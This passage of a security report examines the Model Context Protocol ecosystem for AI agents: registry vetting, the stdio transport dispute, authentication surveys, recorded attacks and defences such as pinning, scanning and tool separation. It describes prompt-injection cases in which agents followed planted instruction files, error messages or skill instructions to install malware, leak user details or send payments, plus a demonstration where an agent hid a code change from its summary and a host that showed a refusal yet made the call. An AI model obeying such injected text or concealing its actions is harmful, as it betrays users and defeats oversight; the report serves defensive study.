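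In the study, all the Smithery servers that Sohail reached were behind a single platform. An attacker who controlled that platform could, in principle, tamper with the text that agents received from all those servers. The study does not show how concentrated remote MCP servers are in general.

### What registries check

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries in late June and early July 2025. Two registries, Smithery and npm, store the servers' files themselves. The other four are indexes that link to files elsewhere, and 99.16% of their 52,539 entries linked to GitHub.

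Nearly everything in those four indexes therefore depends on GitHub. If GitHub went down, people couldn't download new servers from it, though installed ones could keep running, as programs did after the removal of left-pad. If an attacker took over one developer's GitHub account and altered a server there, the indexes would keep sending users to it.

Li and Gao found that the indexes rarely checked whether their entries were still valid. The indexes listed 1,379 servers whose links no longer worked. The owner had deleted the GitHub account in 212 of these cases and renamed it in another 304, so anyone could register the old name. A stranger could therefore have taken over 516 listings, about 1% of the total, though some of these are probably the same server in several indexes.

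The index mcp.so accounted for 209 of the 516 listings and Pulse MCP for only two, although the indexes differ in size. Li and Gao also searched 5,659 user-submitted example configurations displayed on mcp.so. They found nine GitHub credentials that developers had included by mistake, five of which still worked. Mcp.so did not reply to their report, but when they repeated the search, they found only one credential, which had expired.

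The two researchers also wrote a program to look for dangerous servers. It could analyse about 31,000 entries in the four indexes and flagged 833 of them, or 2.7%, for exploitable flaws in their code. When the researchers checked 41 flagged servers by hand, they found that 37 had been flagged correctly. The program found suspicious tool descriptions in only 18 entries, and most of those were demonstrations of the problem. It searched for telltale words, so it could have missed disguised descriptions. Still, attackers seem to have rarely planted instructions in the registries, although they could easily have done so.

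Vetting still appeared weak in April 2026, when OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that 9 of 11 registries had accepted a malicious entry the company submitted as a test. According to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*, GitHub was an exception, which suggests effective checks are practical.

Model Context Protocol describes how the official registry uses internet domain records to verify who may publish under a given name. This makes it harder for a stranger to pose as a known company, but someone with a valid domain can still publish a malicious server.

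An outage of the official Model Context Protocol registry should do little harm. Its maintainers don't guarantee that it will stay online, and they expect other catalogues to copy its entries about once an hour and keep their own versions. But a malicious entry could also spread to those catalogues within hours, and removing it from the registry would not by itself remove it from every copy.

### The dispute over MCP's local transport

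OX Security's test of the registries was part of a larger disclosure about how MCP starts local servers. With the local transport, called stdio, the host launches a server as a program on the same computer and exchanges messages with it. The host's configuration contains the command that starts the program. OX Security found that the official SDKs run the command they receive without checking that it starts an MCP server.

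This is normal if the user wrote the configuration, but if an application lets a stranger influence it, the stranger can run commands on the computer. OX Security ran commands this way on six live platforms and listed ten affected products. At the time of its report, three had a fix and the maker of one had issued a warning. SecurityWeek mentions more than ten patched vulnerabilities, so some of the fixes may have been for products outside the list.

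Only one entry on the list involves prompt injection: in the code editor Windsurf, an injection could cause a command to run without any action by the user. The other entries describe conventional attacks on software. The disclosure is therefore weaker evidence about prompt injection than its link to AI agents might suggest, though the Windsurf case shows that a design choice in the protocol can let a successful injection affect more.

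The company's estimates of scale include more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These numbers measure how widely people use the affected code, so they are an upper bound on how many systems an attacker could exploit. Many installations probably give strangers no way to change the configuration.

Whether the behaviour is a flaw is disputed. OX Security, which sells software security products, asked Anthropic to change it and says Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" is the only word Anthropic put on record. OX Security is the source for Anthropic's fuller explanation, that stdio is a secure default and developers are responsible for checking input. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic later changed its guidance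 to recommend using stdio connections with caution.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's own policy is similar. Under it, a malicious local server can already run code once the user has started it, and the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to limit what a local server can do has to isolate it by other means. The project still treats a problem in this code as a possible vulnerability if an attacker can reach it through a remote connection or use it to escape from a sandbox.

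Both sides have a reasonable case. A function for starting programs has to run the commands it receives, and an SDK can't detect whether they came from a user or a stranger. But if many separate teams make the same dangerous mistake with a function, its default behavior is probably too easy to misuse. OX Security suggested that the SDKs accept only commands on an approved list, or require developers to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode.

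A safer default in the SDKs would probably reach far more projects than OX Security's 30 or so separate disclosures did, but the company's claim that such a change would have protected millions of users instantly is too optimistic. One of the ten products, Upsonic, already had a list of approved commands, and OX Security found a way around it. Developers would also have to install the new SDK and release their products again, the step that made the repair of Log4j so slow. Hosts that don't use an official SDK wouldn't get the change at all.

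How the project is organised affects who could make such a repair. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic remained responsible for the reference SDKs after MCP moved to the Linux Foundation. Under the project's security policy, maintainers who receive a report about one SDK check the others for the same problem so that they can release fixes together. Discussion of stdio also appears to have continued, since the MCP project lists process isolation for local servers among its security group's topics.

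### What a shared platform can improve

A platform that many servers share can apply one rule to all of them. In Sohail's sample, 53 of the 56 Smithery servers (94.6%) required authentication, meaning clients had to prove they had permission to connect, compared with 10 of the 20 other servers (50%). Excluding the three servers in each group that failed to complete a connection, the shares are 100% and 59%.

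Smithery's gateway, which handles every connection to the servers on its platform, requires clients to log in through OAuth, a common standard for granting access to online accounts. Sohail cautions that developers who choose Smithery may be more careful than others. But if the gateway applies this requirement to everyone, the developers' habits can hardly explain the result.

The results are worse when each operator decides separately. In the July 2026 scan of internet-facing servers, *Exposed by Design* found that 380 of the 414 servers tested (91.8%) did not use OAuth. The paper sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but many used fixed keys or passwords. In the one round that counted servers with no protection at all, 106 of 464 (23%) let anyone call their tools. The July scan left out servers that answered with an authentication error, so 91.8% is probably too high for internet-facing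 servers as a whole.

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger group of 7,973 servers.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

About 70% of these servers did not use OAuth, compared with 91.8% in the smaller scan, but 41% had no authentication, compared with 23%. The two studies found their servers in different ways, and neither used a random sample. Zhou and colleagues looked at some of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations, but one that was not gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records.

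Hosting a server on a large platform doesn't automatically make it safer. *Exposed by Design* notes that developers often use general hosting services such as Vercel, Railway and Hugging Face Spaces, which don't require authentication on hosted servers. The safety benefit in Sohail's sample came from a compulsory rule, and a large platform without such a rule could host thousands of open servers.

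Even when a rule requires authentication, servers can implement it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. In 96.6% of them, the flaws involved dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown application register itself with a server automatically. The MCP specification recommended this feature in March 2025 and reduced it to a fallback in November. All 119 servers supported it because the researchers chose servers they could test without registering by hand, so the results don't apply to all OAuth servers. But they show how a recommendation in a shared protocol can lead many developers to build the same difficult feature and get it wrong.

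Authentication also does little against prompt injection. It controls who can call a server and obtain its data, but it doesn't change the text that a permitted agent receives. An attacker who runs a malicious server can also require a login.

Requiring authentication can make injections harder to find. Sohail's scanner could not read the tool descriptions of the 63 servers that required it, which were 82.9% of those that responded. The scanner found nothing suspicious in the seven open servers it could read. Even if those seven were a random sample, finding no cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to 35%, so the result provides almost no evidence about how common malicious descriptions are.

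Sohail presents this as a trade-off between security and the ability to inspect servers, but it need not be a strict one, because a platform can let reviewers see tool descriptions without opening its servers to everyone. The platform is also in a good position to scan the descriptions itself. In 2025, Li and Gao used an API key to get details of the tools on Smithery's servers directly from the platform.

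Shared platforms can also simplify repair. *Exposed by Design* reported 68 vulnerabilities, mostly to individual developers. Some developers fixed the problem within a day, others did not respond for weeks, and some had abandoned projects that were still online. A platform that controls the affected servers could disable or repair them without waiting for each developer. The large web hosts that patched PHP early in October 2026 protected many sites this way.

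### The case for diversity

Since the early 2000s, security researchers have warned that when many computers run the same software, one flaw can compromise them all, just as one disease can destroy a whole harvest if farmers plant only one variety of potato. In *MCP security isn't inevitable*, Stanley also warns that protocols can concentrate risk, but he sees the main problem as the large differences in security between thousands of MCP servers, which common minimum standards could reduce.

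Concentration can lower the average harm while making the worst case much worse. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over any given operator. If an agent uses five servers from five independent operators, the chance that the attacker takes over at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If a single company wrote and ran all five, that chance would be 1%.

Now suppose there are 1,000 such users. With one company, an average of 10 users a year would be exposed, but a takeover would expose all 1,000 at once. With 100 independent, equally popular operators, an average of 49 users a year would be exposed, but each takeover would expose only 50. An individual user is safer with the single company, while an insurer or government that fears a sudden large loss may prefer the 100 operators.

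A hosting platform such as Smithery differs from both cases because the servers on it still have separate developers. The user has to trust five developers and the platform, which raises the chance that at least one is compromised to 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%. The platform lowers the user's risk only if it makes the developers harder to compromise. If its rules halved each developer's chance of being compromised to 0.5%, the user's total risk would be 3.5%. A takeover of the platform could still affect everyone who uses it.

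The example assumes that a large operator is as easy to take over as a small one. A large operator is a more attractive target, but it can also afford better security, and none of these studies measured which effect is stronger.

Spreading servers across networks also has mixed effects on outages. If a task needs five servers on five independent networks, and each network works 99.9% of the time, all five servers will be available 99.5% of the time. If the servers share one such network, they will all be available 99.9% of the time. Using more networks improves availability for the task only if the agent can replace a missing server with another that does the same job, but it does limit how many agents fail at once.

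Using products from different companies doesn't protect against a weakness they all share. In 2025, Li and Gao tested four hosts: Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. None checked that a tool the model chose still existed before trying to call it. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked a harmful call, but at other times displayed a refusal and made the call anyway.

When two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor always called the first one in its list, even if the model had chosen the other. A malicious server could therefore have received requests meant for a legitimate one. Using a mix of hosts would have helped here, because staff who used the other three would not have been affected.

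## What recorded attacks on agent tools show

The publicly recorded attacks on agent tools have been much smaller than they could be, since a shared registry or hosting platform could expose thousands of agents at once. Most didn't need a model to follow an injection. The thirteen cases below date from August 2025 to December 2026. They are not a random sample, since security companies mostly report what their own products catch.

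### A server that copied every email

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. The npm package postmark-mcp was an imitation that let agents send messages through the email service Postmark, which said it had not published its own MCP server on npm. Fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to 17 September, also sent the developer a hidden copy of every email.

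Koi guessed that this affected about 300 organisations, assuming that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each of those was a separate organisation. If each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the developer would have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails daily. Both numbers could be much lower, because one user can account for many downloads and ThaiCERT puts total downloads at just over 1,643, barely more than Koi's figure for a single week.

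The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, listed the package as malicious on 26 September, so the harmful version was probably available for about nine days. People who had already installed it still had to remove it themselves to stop their servers from copying emails.

The case provides little evidence about prompt injection, because the server's code did the copying. The model called an email tool as the user wanted, and the attack worked without any text to mislead the model.

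### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people can extend with skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026, Koi checked all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had reached 824, or just under 8%. Most of the original 341 included instructions for the user to install a supposedly necessary program, which stole passwords, files and cryptocurrency.

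Most of the skills in these totals came from a few attackers. Koi attributed 335 of the first 341 skills to a single campaign. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* traces all 1,184 to 12 accounts, one of which published 677. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish. The shares also don't apply to skills elsewhere. Of the 1.43 million skills that Jia and colleagues examined, only 194 were known to be malicious or to depend on one that was.

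Koi published no victim count. VPN Central mentions thousands of downloads, but a download alone usually caused no harm, because someone or something still had to install the extra program.

ClawHub responded by removing skills and scanning new ones, which reduced the problem but did not end it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five more harmful skills available between February and May. Researchers at another company, JFrog, had publicly reported one of them in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. A server from the first campaign was still in use more than three months after its exposure. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

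Two of the five skills differed from ordinary malware because they acted mainly through instructions to the agent. One presented itself as a financial adviser and had agents recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other had agents pay cryptocurrency into a shared scheme that its operator could exploit. Both are borderline cases of prompt injection. Users chose to install the skills, and agents are supposed to follow a skill's instructions, but the users were misled about what they were installing.

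### Other attacks through code

In most of the other cases, the attacker got malicious code onto a computer or broke into a server directly.

- **Fake MCP servers on GitHub.** The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes two servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency traders. The security firm Apiiro found that they installed malware on Windows as soon as an agent started them, before it called any tool, so an approval step for tool calls would not have helped. The attackers' wallets had received about $49,900 since February. Apiiro did not publish a victim count, and some of the money may have come from the operation's other projects. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) puts the number of live projects at 36 when Apiiro reported them in late November.
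- **The Mittwald breach.** The German web host Mittwald offered customers an MCP server for managing their websites. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, summarises the company's account. An attacker found a flaw in the server, read the session tokens that kept its users logged in, and compromised 56 customer projects.
- **An altered Claude Code extension.** Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reports that an attacker published a malicious version of the extension on the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. According to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026), it gave the attacker lasting access to computers until version 2.1.314 replaced it.
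- **A leaked key.** LiteLLM is a program that passes requests to language models. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how attackers used a leaked key, which nobody had revoked, to steal GitHub credentials and publish a malicious release on PyPI.
- **A fake start-up programme.** The npm packages in The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) installed malware and redirected agents' requests to services that the attackers controlled. Such a position could let an attacker change what an agent reads, but the attack began with ordinary malicious code.

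Two well-known npm compromises belong in the same group. In August 2025, attackers released malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects. Their code tried to make AI coding agents on victims' computers search for valuable files. The attackers were already running code as the user and gave the agents orders in the user's place, which is easy to mistake for prompt injection. The malicious versions of axios, a package that many MCP servers and skills use, were a conventional attack with no special connection to agents.

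### Cases that involved injection

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes the clearest case of an injection that worked on a real user's agent. A customer's coding agent followed an instruction file in the Downloads folder that was disguised as ordinary engineering notes, and it tried to install a malicious npm package. Coding agents read such files when they start work in a folder and treat them as guidance from the user. Forever Security's software, a safeguard separate from the model, blocked the installation.

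Forever Security's researchers showed that a website could save an AGENTS.md file without the user's approval, but nobody knows how the file reached the only known target's computer. The company's title goes further than this evidence by saying that attackers are dropping these files from the web. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* reports that about half of the company's customers had run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and that Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions there. These figures show how many people might be open to the attack.

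*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) distinguishes the discovery of a real attacker's file from the company's tests. OpenAI's coding agent Codex followed the instructions in the attacker's file in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malware. Claude Code followed a different file, written by the researchers, about half the time. Both rates are far above the benchmark results for recent models, probably because agents are built to follow instruction files and are less likely to follow instructions in text from a web page.

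In December 2026, an injection came from a legitimate company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cloud provider's official command-line tool returned error messages instructing AI agents to provide details such as the user's login name, the computer's public address and the agent's instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this a measure against automated abuse and said it would stop returning such prompts. The developer who exposed it had not supplied the data, and there is no evidence that any agent did. Another user could not reproduce the behaviour, so it may have affected few people. Checking where the tool came from would not have prevented this injection, because both the tool and the response were genuine.

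Attackers have also put injections on public websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. The text is evidence of an attempt but doesn't show that any agent paid.

In the most worrying case, an injection may have led to a compromised release of the coding agent Cline. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline on npm that installed OpenClaw on users' computers. A researcher had shown shortly before that an injection in a GitHub issue could expose the project's publishing credentials, and the attacker appears to have used that weakness. If so, one injection against a developer's agent affected many people who never read the injected text.

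### How many cases involved injection

Of the thirteen cases, two were injections alone (Alibaba Cloud and the websites) and two combined an injection with a software compromise (Forever Security's case and probably Cline). Eight were software compromises alone. ClawHub is borderline, so four or five cases involved injection.

The table compares potential and known reach in the six cases with the most detail.

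| Case | Type | Who could have been affected | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Software | Users behind roughly 1,640 downloads | No victim count |
| ClawHub | Mostly software | Anyone who installed one of more than 800 skills | No victim count |
| Mittwald | Software | Customers who used its MCP server | 56 projects compromised |
| Fake GitHub servers | Software | Users of the operation's projects, 36 of them live in November | About $49,900 received |
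| Instruction file | Both | People who run agents in their Downloads folder | One attempt, blocked |
| Alibaba Cloud | Injection | Agents that use its command-line tool | No agent known to have complied |

Only Mittwald's figure counts actual victims. The others count downloads, listings or payments, which can't be reliably converted into a number of people, so any ratio of actual to potential reach would be guesswork for almost every case.

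The share of cases that involved injection is also uncertain, because it depends on which attacks become public. Suppose the true number of attacks is proportional to the number reported, but attacks without injection are *r* times as likely to be reported. Counting ClawHub as a software case, the true share involving injection would be

4*r* / (4*r* + 9)

If injections and software attacks are equally likely to become public, injections make up 31% of attacks. If software attacks are five times as likely to be noticed, that share rises to 69%. But injections are new and newsworthy, while a routine malicious package may get no coverage. If injections are ten times as likely to be reported, their share falls to 4%. We can't tell from the thirteen cases which estimate is closest, but they do show that the package compromises people cite as proof of injection risk are usually not injections.

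### Demonstrations and flaws without known victims

Some of the largest numbers in this field come from flaws and demonstrations rather than recorded attacks. In July 2025, JFrog (2025) announced a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects hosts to remote MCP servers, that could let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer. RedGem's *Critical mcp-remote Vulnerability Enables Remote Code Execution, Impacting 437,000+ Downloads* (2025) measures the flaw's potential reach in downloads. BeyondMachines lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected and version 0.1.16 as the fix. These reports identify no victims, and an attack would have worked only if the user connected to an untrusted server. The flaw's severity score was 9.6, close to Log4Shell's 10.0, but such scores measure how bad a successful attack would be, not how many people it would reach.

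Virtual Uncle's *A Fake Error Message Can Now Hijack Your AI Coding Agent* describes a demonstration by Tenet Security that used text injected into error reports. Tenet reported an 85% success rate and more than 100 confirmed cases of agents running its code. It also counted 2,388 companies as exposed, meaning that an attacker could have tried the method on them, whether or not anyone did.

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four other teams that broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July 2026. The AI Now Institute showed that an agent asked to check untrusted code for security problems could end up running an attacker's code. These results are good evidence that injection can work, but they don't show how often criminals use it.

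In an NVIDIA demonstration reported by daily.dev, a malicious dependency used an instruction file to make a coding agent slow down a program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI concluded that the risk was not significantly greater than that of any compromised dependency. That is reasonable in terms of access, since malicious code can already change files, but injection may make the attack harder to notice by getting the agent to hide the change from its user.

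### Why no case has matched Log4Shell

No attack in this group came close to the reach of Log4Shell, which affected about 17,000 Java packages. Attacks on ordinary npm packages, including axios and the 18 packages compromised in September 2025, had the greatest potential reach. Those packages had many users outside AI, so their reach is weak evidence about agent tools.

The difference exists partly because the ecosystem is young. People mostly installed postmark-mcp and the ClawHub skills directly, unlike Log4j, and an attack on one server did not automatically reach users of another. There are many agent tools, but most have few users. This protection will weaken if a few tools become standard components of many others.

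Quick removal is a less convincing explanation. It probably limited the damage from postmark-mcp, and the malicious releases of Nx, Cline and axios were each available for less than a day. But harmful skills remained on ClawHub for months, and the operation behind the fake GitHub servers took payments from February to November. The package in Forever Security's case belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years.

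The evidence better fits the explanation that attackers prefer simpler methods. Malicious code doesn't have to overcome a model's resistance, so the attackers behind the fake GitHub servers had little reason to use injection. But that preference may change. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing injection tools, and the high success rates in Forever Security's tests suggest that some methods are already reliable enough to be useful.

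Many small attacks could be going undetected. Forever Security's software raised an alert because the agent tried to install a package already known to be malicious. If the file had contained a less recognisable instruction, the company might never have found it. The Alibaba Cloud prompts were discovered because a developer's ordinary requests began to fail. An injection that copied a file and let the user's task finish would be much harder to notice.

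However, poor detection probably doesn't explain why there has been no known event on Log4Shell's scale. An attack on hundreds of thousands of agents would probably lead to stolen accounts, missing money or unusual network traffic that someone would investigate. Thefts from individual users or companies are more likely to stay hidden, because the victim may know that data leaked but not that an agent sent it.

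## Which protections keep working as the ecosystem grows

If small thefts often go unnoticed, users have to rely mainly on prevention, and some preventive measures get weaker or take more work with every added tool. If a company reviews each MCP server before allowing it, and each review has a 1% chance of missing something serious, the chance of at least one miss is 5% with five servers and 33% with forty. The reviewers also have eight times as much work. A control built into the host can cover all forty servers with the same development effort as five.

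Most published defences are not of this kind. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by which part of the system has to enforce them, from the company that trains the model to the registries. Most of them apply to individual tools, leaving persistent gaps at the host, in the network connection and in the supply chain.

### Vetting the hubs

Nobody can check every package on npm, so Zimmermann and colleagues simulated vetting only the most influential maintainers and packages. Vetting a maintainer would mean confirming their identity, teaching them basic security and making sure their account has strong protection. Vetting a package would mean npm analyses each new release before users can install it. The simulation assumes vetting always works, so it excludes vetted maintainers and packages when calculating the average number each package has to trust.

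| Vetted | What an average package still has to trust |
|---|---|
| About 140 maintainers | Half as many maintainers |
| About 600 maintainers | Fewer than five maintainers |
| 300 packages | Half as many packages |
| 1,500 packages | A tenth as many packages |
| 4,000 packages | A twenty-fifth as many packages |

The 140 maintainers were less than 0.1% of the total. Vetting them has such a large effect because trust is concentrated in a few maintainers, which also means the work need not grow in proportion to the registry. Code reviewers, however, have to check the changes in every release. One new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would give them more than 100,000 changed lines to check.

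The method carries over well to the packages that MCP servers depend on and partly to the servers' own code and tool descriptions, but not to the text that servers return. A reviewer who approves one release of a package has approved all the code in it, but an approved server can return new text from a different stranger with every call. For example, GitHub's official server returns public issues accurately, so it also passes any injection in an issue to the model.

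Maloyan and Namiot found some evidence of this limit when they tested an extension to MCP that gives servers signed certificates, labels the origin of some messages and controls the movement of data between servers. The success rate of attacks that crossed from one server to another fell from 61.3% to 8.7%, but for injections in retrieved content it fell only from 47.8% to 18.4%. They attribute most of the remaining risk to content that servers had retrieved legitimately, and say no change to the protocol can remove that risk.

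A company could also vet the sources of text, for example by letting an agent read only documents written by its own staff. But the list of authors usually grows much faster than the list of servers, and it can't be complete for an agent with web search.

### Pinning

In *Pinning Is Futile*, Hao He, Bogdan Vasilescu and Christian Kästner examined whether pinning protects npm users from malicious updates. They took 20,000 projects, half of them npm packages and half other GitHub projects that use npm. For five dates over a year, they worked out what npm would have installed with the developers' real settings and with every direct dependency pinned. They then counted the dependency links that still accepted new versions automatically, since each could let in a malicious release.

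Pinning reduced the average number of these open links only from 432 to 428. Most links are between packages deeper in the tree, whose settings the project's developers don't control. The effect also depended on the size of the project. In the researchers' statistical model, pinning multiplies the number of open links by roughly

e^(−0.519 + 0.084 × ln *n*)

where *n* is the total number of dependencies. A project with 10 dependencies would have 28% fewer open links, and one with 100 would have 12% fewer, but one with 1,000 would have 6% more. The researchers put the point where pinning becomes harmful at 498 dependencies (the rounded coefficients above give a slightly lower number). About 26% of the GitHub projects were above it.

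Pinning can increase the number of open links because of how npm handles version conflicts. If one package requires exactly version 1.2.0 of a component and another requires 1.3.0 or later, npm installs both versions, and each can bring in further dependencies that accept new releases. Most other package managers allow only one version of each component, so the researchers expect pinning there to cause more conflicts but not more open links.

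Pinned projects also had more dependencies with known vulnerabilities, an average of 2.7 compared with 2.1. This comparison assumes developers never update a pinned version by hand, so those who do would fare better. The researchers recommend that applications use a lock file to freeze the whole dependency tree, as Corelight did with its MCP servers.

The second simulation used the network of 1.57 million npm packages to test how well a few maintainers could protect everyone else. The chosen maintainers pin their dependencies, review every update, reject the malicious ones and adopt the rest immediately. An attacker compromises one of the 1,000 packages with the greatest impact, measured by downloads. Without defences, an average attack would affect 1.93% of npm downloads.

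| Packages defended | Reduction with npm's current pinning | Reduction if packages could pass on their lock files |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 51% |
| 100 | 30% | 76% |

With 100 defended packages, an average attack would affect 1.35% of downloads under npm's current rules and 0.47% under the proposed ones. Currently, an npm package can pin only its direct dependencies for its users. The proposed rules would let it pass on its lock file too, which would protect users from malicious updates at every level below it. These results are optimistic, since real reviewers would miss some malicious updates and take time to catch the others. Even so, they suggest that pinning works better when the maintainers of a hundred important packages do it for their users than when every developer has to do it.

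Pinning a local server to one version can keep its code and tool descriptions from changing unexpectedly. Users can't pin a remote server, but a host could save the descriptions a user approved and ask for approval again if they change. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) may make the descriptions easier to compare, because it recommends that servers list their tools in a consistent order. Users can't pin the content a tool returns, because people use tools such as search to get new text.

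### Scanning

Automated scanners currently give unreliable warnings, though they are the obvious way to check a hundred thousand servers. MCPZoo is a collection of 64,611 MCP servers, and Chen and colleagues got more than 37,000 of them running to test how they behave. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also often disagreed.

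A server can have several alerts, so this doesn't mean that more than half of the flagged servers are safe. But a warning that applies to 97 of 100 servers can't help anyone choose between them, and users will probably learn to ignore it.

Even a much better scanner would produce mostly false alarms if malicious servers are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 servers are malicious, and a scanner catches 99 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 5,094 alarms, and 98% of them are false. If the registry grows tenfold and the proportion of malicious servers stays the same, reviewers will have about 51,000 alarms to check.

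A scanner can reduce false alarms by testing whether each suspected flaw can be exploited. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes one that looks for places where outside input could reach a dangerous operation in a server's code, then attempts an attack to confirm the flaw. In a random sample of 500 servers, the initial code analysis took an average of 83 seconds per server, and the whole process took about 15 minutes. At that speed, one scanner would need almost two years to check all 64,611 servers in MCPZoo, but a hundred running in parallel could finish in a week.

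Computing time is therefore not the main obstacle. A failed attack doesn't prove that a server is safe, and these flaws are ordinary software bugs rather than injections. Scanning a server's code also can't reveal what text a stranger will post next week on a website the server reads.

### Keeping tools apart

A host can limit the damage from an injection by restricting how data moves between servers. Maloyan and Namiot measured both the protection this gives and its effect on ordinary work.

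| Data moving between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always allowed | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user prevented almost half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and reduced task completion by 6.8 percentage points. Strict separation lowered the attack success rate by another 23 points but reduced completion by another 25.6 points. Many useful tasks need more than one server. For example, an agent may read a settings file through one server and then query a database through another, which strict separation would prevent.

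Maloyan and Namiot also tried instructing the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. This lowered the attack success rate to 47.2%, a much smaller improvement, and it still relied on the model to follow that instruction rather than the attacker's.

The paper attributes the MCP extension's 87.4% task completion rate to its asking for the user's approval by default. But the 8.7% success rate it reports for cross-server attacks on the extension is the same as for strict separation, under which agents completed only 61.8% of tasks. A single setting may therefore not achieve both the 8.7% and the 87.4%.

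Strict separation should keep working as a user adds servers, because an injection can affect only the server it came through, however many others there are. It will probably also block more tasks, since people connect more servers to combine them. Maloyan and Namiot didn't test either trend.

The benefit also shrinks as models become more resistant. If a model follows only 0.1% of injections, halving that rate prevents one successful attack in every 2,000 injections. The approval rule might still cause about 7 tasks in every 100 to fail, most of which would have contained no injection. Separation is then worthwhile mainly where a single attack could do serious harm. A company could lose fewer tasks by separating only the tools that together supply the three capabilities in Willison's model. An agent that reads the web could still use a calculator or a map without asking for approval, but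 it couldn't pass instructions to an agent with access to customer records.

### Human approval and prompt fatigue

The 31.7% success rate depends on users reading every approval request carefully. Maloyan and Namiot warn that people may develop alert fatigue and click "Allow" out of habit, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

A simple calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose users read a share *a* of the requests and approve the rest without looking, and that attacks are equally likely to fall in either group. Then

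attack success rate = 61.3% − 29.6% × *a*

If users read half of the requests, the rate is 46.5%, about the same as Maloyan and Namiot achieved with a single instruction and no requests. If users read a tenth of them, it is 58.3%.

Adding tools probably lowers *a*, because an agent with more tools tends to make more calls. A user whose agent asks permission 200 times a day, at ten seconds per request, spends 33 minutes a day on approvals. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the user will go an average of 50 working days before seeing one they should refuse. More resistant models make harmful requests rarer, which gives the user less reason to check each request carefully. *Pinning Is Futile* mentions the same kind of fatigue among developers who use Dependabot, a service that notifies them of updates to their software's dependencies.

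Only 37.2% of open-source hosts make the agent wait for approval. The rest could easily add a request before every call, but users would soon tire of answering. Asking only about actions that are expensive or hard to undo should work better, because the number of requests would then depend on how often the agent takes such actions.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol gives servers a new way to ask users questions. A server can respond to a call with a request for more information, and the host then repeats the call with the user's answer. In the protocol's announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says this can be used to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. The operator of a malicious server has no reason to request confirmation, so the host needs its own list of actions that require approval.

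Users also have to be able to recognise a genuine request. Through an extension called MCP Apps, the revision lets servers display interactive panels inside the host. Any action a panel starts goes through the same consent process as an ordinary tool call (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But *The New MCP Specification* (Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri) points out that an attacker who gets harmful content into a panel could show the user a fake request for sensitive information. The panels run in a sandbox, which makes it harder for this content to take over the host but doesn't prevent it from misleading the user.

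### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

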